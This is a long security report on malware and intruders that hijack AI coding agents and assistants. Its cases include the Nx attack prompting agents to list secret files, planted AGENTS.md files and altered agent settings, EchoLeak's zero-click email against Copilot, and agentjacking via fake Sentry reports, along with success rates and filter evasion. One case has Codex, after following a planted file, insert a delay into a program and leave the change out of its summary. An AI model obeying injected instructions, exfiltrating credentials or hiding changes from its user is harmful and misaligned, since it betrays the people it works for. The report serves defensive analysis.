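Paul McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four wordings of the request. He gave each one to Claude and Gemini on an isolated Mac, in the same unrestricted mode that QUIETVAULT had used. The success rates ranged from 0 to 100%.

| General aim of the request | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Find cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
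| List text files, as a supposed security test | 50% | 100% |
| List configuration and other text files | 0% | 20% |
| List configuration files only | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are rough. Claude's 20% comes from two successes in ten runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. For Gemini's last result, McCarty mentions five runs, two of which created the list where the attacker wanted it. Elsewhere he says only that he repeated the test or ran it several times. Claude's last result is also hard to reconcile with his remark that Claude seemed to find 89 files every time.

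The results also depended on where McCarty started the agents. He used an empty folder, so an agent that stayed there found nothing and counted as a failure. On a victim's computer, the same agent might have started in a project folder containing real keys, as McCarty himself points out about people who used the Nx editor extension.

His tests counted as successful if the agent produced a list of files, even if most of them contained no secrets. Claude listed 181,071 files in response to the supposed security test, and Gemini once listed about 408,000. An attacker would still have to work out which files mattered, which was the part of the job that a language model might have done better than a simple search program.

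McCarty and Wiz disagree about which wording the models refused. In McCarty's tests, Claude always refused when asked to look for cryptocurrency wallets and always complied when the request was described as a security test. Wiz reports that mentioning a security test led to refusals on victims' machines. Wiz saw far more machines but gives no refusal rate for each wording. McCarty knew which request he had sent, but he used one computer and ran his tests after the attack, when the companies might already have changed their models. Neither set of results is enough to say which wording Claude was more likely to refuse.

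The attacker probably didn't know either. They changed the prompt's wording three times in about two hours, and one of the new versions failed every time in McCarty's Gemini tests. McCarty concludes that the attacker had not tested the later versions properly and was experimenting on real victims. Attackers who use PowerShell rarely have this problem, because they can try a command on their own Windows machine and expect much the same behaviour on a victim's.

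### Why use an unreliable tool

Wiz points out that the attacker could more easily have asked a model for a file-searching program in advance, tested it, and put the finished code in the malware. That would have avoided the risk of an agent refusing, and the program would have worked on the half of victims' machines that had no agent. It also would not have sent requests to AI companies, which could record them and block the attack if it continued.

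The attackers may have used the agents to avoid detection. Any trusted tool attracts less suspicion, and an agent may also write different commands each time, which makes them harder to recognise. Researchers who run suspicious software on a test machine would see this behaviour only if the machine had an agent installed.

The rest of QUIETVAULT makes this explanation less convincing. It stole tokens with ordinary code that a scanner could examine, and it published the results under a conspicuous name. It also changed the victim's settings so that the computer would try to shut down whenever they opened a new terminal. An attacker who wanted only a few undisturbed hours might accept all this, but it would be odd to add an AI agent for stealth and then make the infection obvious to the victim.

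In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), McCarty gives more weight to what the agent could do and calls the method an evolution of living off the land. The article presents the agent as a search tool that could adapt to each computer. In principle, that is a sensible reason to call the method an evolution, because a model might notice a password in an oddly named file that a fixed program's author hadn't thought to look for. In practice, the attacker's requests described at length what to look for, so the agents had little to work out themselves.

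Wiz guesses that the attackers in these early cases used AI mainly for its novelty. Nobody has published evidence of the Nx attacker's motives, but the guess fits the poor testing. The attacker also had little to lose. If an agent refused or failed, the attacker still had the tokens QUIETVAULT stole, and with well over a thousand victims, even a low success rate would produce some extra files.

### What the attacker gained from the agents

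The agents gave QUIETVAULT almost no extra access, because the malware already ran with the developer's permissions. In some cases the agent could reach less than the malware, because Gemini's folder limit applied only to Gemini. An agent connected to the developer's email or company documents could have given the attacker more access, but the attacker asked only for files on the computer.

It is harder to judge whether using the victims' agents helped hide the attack, because nobody has compared how often security software noticed QUIETVAULT on machines with and without an agent. Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known the attack affected them. There is a simpler explanation for this than the agents hiding the attack, which is that the stolen data often appeared in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers did not monitor.

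The requests were in plain English inside packages that anyone could download, so researchers could read what the attacker wanted and track how the wording changed. An intruder who types a request directly into a victim's agent might leave much less for investigators to find.

The agents could turn a description of useful files into a working search, and on McCarty's Mac, Gemini corrected its command after the first one failed. But they often searched the wrong place and chose worthless files. A competent programmer could have written a more reliable search, and QUIETVAULT's author evidently managed the rest of the theft without the victims' agents.

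Nx stopped using a long-lived token to publish its packages, and a person must now approve each release. These changes address the stolen token and would have mattered just as much if QUIETVAULT had contained no AI. Nx (2026) reports a separate attack in May 2026, in which a malicious version of its editor extension was available for 39 minutes. That attack began after a contributor's computer installed a poisoned package from another project.

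### Later malware that used installed agents

The closest successor to the Nx attack appeared in February 2026, in an editor extension for Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Van der Zee and Burckhardt (2026) report in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* that two versions of the extension contained code missing from the project's public repository. The code launched AI coding agents already on the developer's machine, gave them few restrictions, and prompted them to inspect the system. Its purpose was to collect and send out sensitive information, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

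This attacker relied more heavily on the agents than the Nx attacker had. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, the extension targeted five agents, compared with three in the Nx attack. It instructed them to gather the secrets and send them out, whereas QUIETVAULT had requested only a list and used ordinary code for the theft. The extension's second version, released a day after the first, instructed the agents to write a report and publish it in a GitHub repository.

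This approach has produced no known haul comparable to the one from Nx, even though the Trivy attacker had newer agents to work with. The malicious versions were available for about 34 hours, much longer than the Nx packages, but the blog reports that no public repository with the expected name exists. The first version encouraged the agents to send data by any route they could find, so some theft may have left no such trace. But an agent that has to find the secrets, write them up and send them out has more chances to refuse or fail than one that only lists files.

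A worm called SANDWORM_MODE, also from February 2026, looked for six kinds of secret. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that it took five of them directly, using ordinary code. It left the sixth, credentials for cloud services and remote servers, to the developer's AI assistant. The worm added a set of tools to the assistant and hid instructions to collect the credentials in the tools' descriptions, whereas QUIETVAULT had started the assistant and given it an order. SC Media lists five assistants that SANDWORM_MODE could alter in this way.

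This is prompt injection, and it has a practical advantage over the Nx method. The developer starts the assistant as part of normal work, so security software has no unexplained launch to detect. But the attacker has to wait for the developer to start it, and the model can still refuse. It is unclear how many credentials the assistants handed over.

*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec that new versions of the Aoki malware can steal keys for coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Unlike the Nx method, this theft does not depend on an agent following instructions to search its user's computer.

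*Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that npm stopped running installation scripts by default on 8 July 2026. This restricted the route that QUIETVAULT had taken onto most machines. Less than a month later, a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm was altering the settings of code editors and AI agents so that its code would run when a developer opened a project or started a session with an agent.

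## Altered settings and planted instruction files in 2026 intrusions

QUIETVAULT started its victims' agents itself. In three cases that Google and the security company Forever Security disclosed between September and November 2026, the attackers instead tampered with files that a coding agent loads when a developer starts it. Some of these files hold settings for the agent's software, which take effect without the model, and others hold instructions, which work only if the model follows them.

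### Settings and instructions

When a developer starts a coding agent in a project folder, the agent's software first reads its settings. These may include a command that runs automatically at the start of every session, such as one that updates a library. If an attacker has replaced that command with one that downloads malware, the software runs it without involving the model, so the model cannot refuse.

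The same folder may contain a file of instructions for the agent, such as to test its work before finishing. The software only passes this text to the model, so an attacker who rewrites the file needs the model to read and follow the new instructions. The model may refuse or do the job badly, as the agents in the Nx attack often did.

Altering settings resembles a much older kind of attack. Many programs run a list of commands when they start, and attackers have long added their own, as QUIETVAULT did to its victims' terminals. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that set seven configuration files to run the same malware. The files belonged to the AI tools Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, the code editor VS Code, and three programs that install software libraries. Miasma used all of them in the same way, as programs that run commands automatically.

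In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) of Google make a similar distinction between files that execute commands and files that instruct an agent. They add two more groups: files that control what an agent connects to, and extensions that add other people's code. They found examples of all four among files submitted to VirusTotal.

| What the file does | Example | Detection by ordinary scanners |
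|---|---|---|
| Executes commands | An editor's task file in a supposed coding challenge | None for several days |
| Instructs the agent | A file telling an agent to send out its user's credentials | None for nearly two months |
| Controls connections | Settings that send Claude Code's traffic to another company's server | No formal detections for one of the companies' public sites |
| Adds code | An editor extension containing protest software | None for more than a week |

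The coding challenge resembled North Korean campaigns that trick IT professionals into infecting their own computers. The settings that redirected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are harder to classify. They don't start a program or need the model to comply, but they could give the other company the user's prompts, source code and credentials. Google did not show that either company had stolen anything. One sells access for cryptocurrency, so some users may have installed the settings on purpose.

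These examples show what was in circulation but not how often it worked. Skill files teach an agent a particular task, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra saw a steady rise during 2026 in submissions of skill files containing risky or malicious instructions. They note that not all of these were necessarily harmful, and they don't report whether any agent followed the instructions in the file that requested credentials.

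### UNC6780 and the assistants' project folders

UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, is a criminal group that steals credentials by poisoning open-source software. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that UNC6780 had begun targeting AI environments. It described more of UNC6780's methods on 8 September.

*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group's malware, Dustmaker, could steal tokens from the automated systems that build software on GitHub. The group then used the tokens to publish poisoned packages that passed automated trust checks. By contrast, the Nx attacker's packages lacked the usual signed record.

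Dustmaker also added or changed files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that this let the malware create commands that ran automatically when a tool started or built a project, and use malicious configuration files to push AI assistants into running the group's scripts. The automatic commands needed no decision from a model. With the configuration files, Mitchell does not say whether the assistant's software ran the scripts directly or the model had to agree first.

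In either case, the group relied little or not at all on a model's skill, because it had already written the scripts and a model could at most run one. It also gained little immediate access, because Dustmaker was already running on the developer's machine. But an automatic command could run the malware again after the developer had removed the poisoned package.

The clearest benefit to the attackers was that the files were hard to notice. According to Coker, Google believes they blended into developer "noise", the mass of files and activity that normal programming produces. A developer who sees a coding assistant's folder in a project has no particular reason to suspect it.

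Mitchell reports that UNC6780 also put text in the comments of its code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. Unlike an automatic command, this text works only if the scanner's model responds as the attacker hopes, and Mitchell gives no success rate.

The group also stole credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. Average prices for such accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell. Google expects other attackers to copy UNC6780, partly because its malware is now open source.

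### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an incident on one customer's machine in which the model did have to cooperate. The account comes from a vendor that sells security products for computers that run AI agents.

Forever's software stopped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as it was about to install a malicious npm package. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for roughly two years, but it was already known by then, so blocking it was routine. Unusually, Codex was following an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes. Forever reports that no malicious code ran and that nobody knew how the file had got there.

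Forever proposes that a website could have planted the instruction file, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but this check does not apply to an instruction file because it is only text. If the user later starts an agent in the folder, the agent may treat the file as the user's own instructions.

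To test the idea, Forever built a web page that delivered the file and ran the attack on an isolated machine. Codex followed the attacker's original file and ran the real malicious package. Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The file's instructions made the agents change their own configuration, after which an attacker could install malware or take over the user's account. Once the configuration has changed, the attacker may no longer need the model to follow instructions.

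*A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that Codex followed the planted file more than nine times in ten and Claude Code about half the time. These figures come from a blog post about the research, and without the number of tries it is hard to tell how precise they are. They do fit the general point that an instruction file's success rate depends on the model, whereas a start-up command runs whichever model the agent uses.

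The tests show that a website could deliver such a file, but not that one did here. Other malware could have put it there, or the customer could have downloaded it with something else. What the attacker gained depends on where the file came from. A website has no right to run programs on a visitor's computer, so an attacker who started from one would have gained the user's access through the agent, much as Tymshare's customer gained access through the compiler. Malware already running on the machine would have had most of that access.

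The attacker needed little of Codex's skill. Codex had to understand and carry out written instructions, which a browser or text editor would not do. But it did not have to find a target or work out a plan, because the instructions led to a package the attacker had already prepared. Using the agent also gave the attacker some cover, since developers often have agents install packages, but it did not hide a package that security software already recognised.

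Forever Security probably overstates how many people this attack threatens. It warns that everyone who uses both a coding assistant and a browser is exposed, even if they make no mistake. But the attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which many developers may never do.

Forever's usage figures don't settle the question. It reports that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, but also that half of the companies it measured have employees who use these assistants at all. Both could be true only if nearly every company with an assistant also had someone using it in that folder. Forever's customers are companies, so one employee might be enough for a whole company to be counted. Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, where an agent could visit a malicious page while nobody is watching.

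### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the cryptocurrency firms

On 16 November 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, its report on the previous quarter. The report describes how MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group, broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) lists the group's other names as UNC1069 and MASAN.

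According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, the group began its attacks by creating false recruiter profiles on careers websites, with photographs that Google recognised as AI-generated. It invited its targets to fake online meetings, where a page prompted them to fix a supposed technical problem by running a diagnostic script, which gave the attackers their foothold.

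They then moved into the companies' internal code repositories and altered the settings for Claude Code. When someone next started Claude Code with those settings, it downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) adds that the group labelled its GitHub access tokens as Microsoft Copilot so they would look like part of another AI tool.

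The attackers could run commands through Claude Code's settings without needing a flaw in the software. Cornelißen explains that these settings can include commands that run at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Anthropic's documentation says teams can keep the settings file in the repository to give everyone the same configuration. Anyone who can change that file can therefore make a command run on the computer of every team member who starts Claude Code in that repository.

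This is a stronger use of a settings file than UNC6780's because it could extend the attackers' access. They could start with one employee who had fallen for the fake meeting and reach others who had never heard from the recruiter, as soon as those employees got the latest version of the company's code and began work. The attack was also well disguised, because the file came from the company's own repository and the download began when a developer started a familiar tool.

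The altered settings made Claude Code run the attackers' command without its model choosing the backdoor or deciding to download it, so better safety training would not have stopped the command. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports that Google described the campaign as an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon. That description fits the recruiters' photographs and the scripts that loaded the malware, which Google thinks language models probably wrote. It fits the altered settings less well, since the same method would work with any program that runs commands from a shared project file.

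Other companies may find it hard to check whether they have been attacked in the same way. Cornelißen notes that Google did not publish technical signs of SOMBERMEME or identify which kind of automatic command the group used. Companies can still inspect their repositories for start-up commands that nobody on the team remembers adding.

### Trust prompts

One response from coding agent companies is the trust prompt, which asks the user whether to trust a folder before the agent works there normally. *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) reports that Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each added one in August 2026. The same updates let their agents run unattended for longer, so a person may be there less often to notice a problem.

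A trust prompt should help most when the folder comes from a stranger. It would give a job applicant who opens a coding challenge a chance to stop before the project's commands run. But the applicant wants the job and expects to run the project, so they may approve it without reading every file.

The prompt would help less against MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Employees at a cryptocurrency firm have good reason to trust their employer's repository, and they may have approved it long before the attackers changed the settings. To protect them, the agent would have to detect the new command and ask for approval again. A user may also trust their own Downloads folder, even though other people's files regularly arrive there.

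Folder prompts also don't protect against tampering with the agent's own add-ons, because a user who approves only trustworthy folders can still install a backdoored extension. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes how a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October. It affected Windows and macOS users who installed or updated the extension from there during that time. According to an Anthropic employee, the versions on Anthropic's official channels were safe.

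### Is it a vulnerability?

Companies and researchers disagree about whether an agent that follows a malicious project file has a security flaw. NVIDIA demonstrated an attack in which a compromised software library wrote an instruction file for Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised library.

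OpenAI's argument is strong on access. A malicious library can often run its own code with the developer's permissions, so it may not need an agent to do damage. But the agent helps hide the harmful change, which appears to be part of its work, and a colleague who relies on the summary won't learn about it. NVIDIA therefore treats the attack as a new dimension of an existing supply-chain risk.

The argument is weaker for a file that arrives from a website, because the attacker has no compromised library on the computer and needs the agent to get access. Forever Security still partly agrees with OpenAI, in that it thinks the agents' makers have nothing to patch. It compares an agent that follows a planted file to a browser that displays a phishing page, since both programs are working as designed.

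The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. Browsers display phishing pages, but they also warn users about many of them. An agent could likewise ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder or ask before using one. The model would still have difficulty telling whose instructions to follow, but this would close the route that Forever tested. Forever has a commercial interest in customers believing that they must manage the risk themselves.

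The design of instruction files is part of the problem. Several coding agents use the AGENTS.md format, which *When your repo starts talking*, from the vendor Prompt Security, criticises for having no security model. The format does not separate documentation from instructions with special authority, and it does not tell agent makers how to handle files from untrusted sources. Its published guidance also accepts that an agent may follow the file without supervision. Prompt Security demonstrated the problem with a project file that caused an assistant to email out internal data.

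### Reviewing project files

Until the makers settle these questions, companies can control who changes the files. Cornelißen recommends reviewing agents' settings and instruction files like program code, with named people responsible for approving changes. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra advise companies to define which of these files a repository may contain and to require a review before accepting changes.

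A review could have stopped MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's altered settings from reaching other employees, if the attackers could not approve the change themselves. A reviewer could question a new command that downloads a program without knowing anything about language models. An instruction file is harder to judge because a harmful request can look like ordinary advice to a programmer, and colleagues do not review files that arrive in someone's Downloads folder.

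## Assistants hijacked by the content they read

The Nx and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE attackers already had code on a victim's computer or access to a company's repository when they used the victims' agents. An outsider with neither can send a message and wait for an assistant to read it during ordinary work. Researchers have shown that this works on widely used products, but there is little evidence of real victims.

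### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Before answering an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds any relevant material to the text its model reads. Outsiders can't ask Copilot questions, but they can put text in a mailbox it searches by emailing an employee.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, now part of Cato Networks, found a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let a single email make Copilot disclose private data. Suppose the accounts clerk asks Copilot about the company's leave policy. An outsider has sent an email that seems to cover the subject, so Copilot retrieves it with the real policy. The email also contains instructions for Copilot to put sensitive information into its answer, in a form that makes the clerk's software send it to the outsider. Researchers call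 this a "zero-click" attack because the clerk doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Copilot had several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links, but the researchers got past all of them. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack could leak anything in the text the model was reading, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. This was only part of what the clerk had permission to open, but Copilot had just selected it as relevant to the clerk's work.

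The outsider didn't need to know what the company called its files or which ones mattered, because Copilot gathered the material and its model could pick out the most sensitive part. In SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim describes the model as "being used against itself". Ravia calls the model's abilities a double-edged sword, because a model that can handle complicated business requests can also follow an attacker's complicated instructions. The agents in the Nx attack, by contrast, often returned harmless project files. Ravia gives no figures for how often Copilot retrieved the email or how well it chose what to leak.

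### Severity and repair

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, or "high", according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Even the lower score is for an attack that requires no account for the attacker and no action by the user. It reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, but no damage to the data or the service.

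Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the two companies disclosed it on 11 June. Customers were therefore exposed for several months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, and Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected them.

No real victim is known. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access users' data, and Ravia says the same. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind. By "real-world" they mean that it worked on a product in commercial use, and they also report no sign that anyone used it maliciously.

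Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that EchoLeak extended an attack researchers had already seen in a dozen products. He blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Microsoft blocked the route Aim had found for sending data out, but an assistant that searches a mailbox will always have access to private data and be exposed to hostile text.

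Microsoft has since recorded further flaws in the same assistant. *CVE-2026-42824* has almost the same official description as EchoLeak, which suggests a similar weakness but doesn't prove one. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak. Microsoft says it has fully dealt with both.

### Agentjacking

In 2026 the security company Tenet tested a similar attack on coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. If a web page fails in a visitor's browser, it can report the error to Sentry using a key in the site's public code. Anyone can use the key to submit reports, but not to read them. Many developers connect a coding agent to Sentry and ask it to fix the reported errors.

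Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack it calls "agentjacking". An outsider submits a false error report containing what looks like Sentry's advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks an AI coding agent to deal with the error, the agent follows the advice and runs a software package the outsider prepared. The package has the developer's permissions, so it could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

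Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would accept false reports. In its tests, more than 100 agents acted on such reports. Their owners ranged from independent developers to large corporations, and TechSpective (2026) reports that one was a company worth about $250 billion. Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that the package the agents ran was Tenet's own test code, so no criminal was involved.

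*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether the 85% comes from the outside organisations or from Tenet's own machines. The figure of 2,388 is not a count of vulnerable agents, because an organisation can use Sentry without connecting an agent to it.

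Tenet sells security for AI agents and argues that only checking the agent as it runs can catch this attack. Its test is still stronger evidence than a demonstration on a researcher's own computer, because other people had set up the agents for their own work.

Agentjacking requires less capability from the model than EchoLeak did. The agent only has to follow the advice and run a finished package, whereas Copilot had to find the valuable information. The damage could be greater, though, because the outsider ends up with a program running on the developer's computer. An intruder could use this ordinary foothold to run PowerShell or any other tool on the machine.

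The models' inability to separate instructions from data, which Tenet blames, is only part of the cause. Sentry also accepts reports from strangers, and the software connecting it to the agent delivers them as if they were Sentry's own output. The companies involved could change that without changing the model, but the agents' disregard for warnings suggests that labelling the reports as untrusted would not be enough.

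### What changes without a foothold

Volt Typhoon had to break in through a firewall or similar equipment before it could use Windows' own tools, and the Nx attacker had to get malware onto developers' machines. EchoLeak required only an employee's email address, and agentjacking required only a key that anyone could find in a website's code.

Intruders normally live off the land after breaking in, but in both these cases the victim's own tool fetches the attack from outside. The attacker starts with no rights, so almost all the access comes from the agent, as in Hardy's confused deputy.

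This also makes it easy to attack many victims at once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. Tenet warns that an attacker could send the same false report to thousands of projects.

The outsider gives up a lot of control in return. Volt Typhoon's operators could try a command, look at the result and adjust the next one. Someone who sends an email has to write the instructions in advance, for a system they can't see, and wait until an employee asks a suitable question. If the assistant ignores the email, they may never find out why. They also depend on the model to work out what is valuable, unless they have prepared everything beforehand, as in agentjacking.

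Brodt and colleagues would describe the starting point differently, because they say prompt injection itself creates a foothold in the text the model is reading. That foothold is much weaker than a stolen login because it normally lasts only as long as the conversation. It can last longer if the instructions get into the assistant's saved memory or a document it will retrieve again.

Attackers can rarely keep sending instructions through a hijacked assistant, either. Only two of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues examined allowed this. One was a demonstration on ChatGPT in October 2024, and the other was an attack on Microsoft Copilot that researchers disclosed in January 2026. In several other cases, the agent ran ordinary malware, which the attacker used to control the computer instead.

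### The count of multi-stage incidents

Security staff often divide an attack into a series of stages, called a kill chain, to see where they could interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, propose one for attacks that begin with a prompt, which they call "promptware". It has seven stages:

- getting hostile instructions into the text the model reads
- overcoming the model's refusals or other restrictions
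- exploring what the assistant can reach
- surviving beyond a single exchange
- receiving new orders from the attacker
- spreading to other agents, users or systems
- achieving the attacker's aim, such as stealing data

The paper's 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of them went through four or more stages, though the paper's breakdown by period adds up to 22. No case went through more than five stages.

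| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The paper calls these cases "incidents and studies", and most are demonstrations by researchers. It counts a security company's test on its own account the same as a theft. EchoLeak is one of the four-stage cases, although it is not known to have harmed anyone.

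The paper also applies its stages loosely. It counts EchoLeak's email as surviving beyond a single exchange because the email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. It counts the automatic mixing of the email with internal material as overcoming restrictions, although this is not the same as getting a model to do something it would refuse. The figures show that researchers have found longer and more varied attacks as companies have given assistants more tools, but they can't show how often criminals use these attacks.

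### Real victims and real attempts

Brodt and colleagues identify very few losses. They date the first real-world financial damage to November 2024, when someone took $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. But this happened in a public contest that invited people to talk the agent into paying out. The winner also wrote to the agent directly, so the agent was not hijacked by text it had fetched.

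The source the paper cites for a December 2024 test of ChatGPT's search tool mentions a cryptocurrency theft through hidden text, but names no victim or amount. The paper also cites a theft from AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot, as an example of financial harm. According to one of the paper's own references, the thief had gained access to the bot's control panel, which would make the theft an ordinary break-in.

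That leaves at most one theft through fetched text among the 36 cases, and there is almost no detail about it. The paper identifies no company that lost data to a malicious outsider because its assistant read a hostile message, and neither does Tenet's test. The SANDWORM_MODE worm was a real attack that used prompt injection, but its makers already had malware on the developer's machine.

Victims may be hard to find, since an employee who received EchoLeak's answer would have seen little reason to report it. Attempts are easier to count, at least on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched for known forms of prompt injection in a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches, many of which were articles and research papers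 about prompt injection.

Among the genuine examples, SecurityWeek lists pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and some malicious attacks. A few sites tried to make a visitor's assistant delete all the files on the computer. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's view that these attempts were unlikely to work and that most seemed to come from individuals experimenting or playing pranks. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many there were.

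A search like this would miss the attacks that matter most here because it covered neither private email nor error reports. It could also find only known patterns, and EchoLeak's email had got past a filter built to recognise injected instructions. The security company Proofpoint has also looked at these techniques. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that several were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

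### The comparison with SQL injection

In his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection had become dangerous. Security staff who have dealt with SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have a complete fix, which companies could apply before such attacks became common. The Centre had encouraged the comparison two years earlier by suggesting that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

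His reason is that a language model, unlike a database, can't keep commands apart from data. He says fixes for other old flaws enforce the same separation. In a buffer overflow, for example, excess input spills into memory that the program uses for something else. Some processors can now label memory by its purpose and enforce the difference.

David C therefore advises companies to stop waiting for a complete fix and to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He says they should assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit a language model. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. EchoLeak is evidence for his concern about filters.

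He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to produce safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he expects that a similar wave of breaches may follow. A year later, the public evidence shows more attempts but no such wave. That is only mildly reassuring, because SQL injection also took more than ten years to peak.

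Other specialists have mostly agreed with him. In April 2026, Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but mainly because they think prompt injection can do more damage. They say it can affect anything the application has permission to use, while SQL injection is largely confined to the database. This understates SQL injection, which David C notes can sometimes let an attacker run programs on the database server. They make a sounder point about reliability: a database gives the same result every time, but a model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time.

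Ravia had been more hopeful six months earlier. He compared EchoLeak to one kind of buffer overflow, which engineers made impossible to exploit in most circumstances by defining it precisely and building a specific protection. He wanted researchers to do the same for emails that make an assistant draw on internal data. Aim was selling a protection of this kind. David C's argument suggests why the comparison may fail: the protection against overflows relies on a fixed memory layout, and a model's text has no fixed boundary to guard.

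Brodt and colleagues classify some designs as true prevention, including those that keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. These designs separate instructions from data in the ordinary software around the model, as David C also recommends, but they don't make the model itself any better at telling the two apart. Brodt and colleagues also found that every such preventive measure made the assistant significantly less useful.

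## Small models built into browsers and personal computers

EchoLeak and agentjacking gave outsiders access through tools that already had it. An on-device model has no such access, so it is useful mainly to an intruder who already has a foothold and wants help with the attack. Many people now have such a model without having chosen one. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano, a 2-to-4-gigabyte model that can process text and images, to ordinary desktop computers. Microsoft is adding a similar model to the Edge browser and offers another to applications on some Windows PCs.

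Two studies have tested what an intruder could do with a model on the victim's own computer. Both are laboratory work.

### A model that writes the malware's code

In a paper released in 2025 and published in IEEE Security & Privacy in 2026, Oesch and colleagues examined how attackers might use the models that people install and run themselves. Other researchers had already built malware that used a remote model to write some of its code, but a defender could stop it by blocking its connection to the model. Oesch and colleagues argue that open models are now small and capable enough to write such code on the victim's machine.

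In the scenario, an attacker has got into an employee's account and wants to avoid both known malware and the Windows tools that defenders watch most closely. The demonstration program used one of Google's openly available Gemma models to write its malicious functions as it ran. It then deleted files from a dataset someone was using to train another model.

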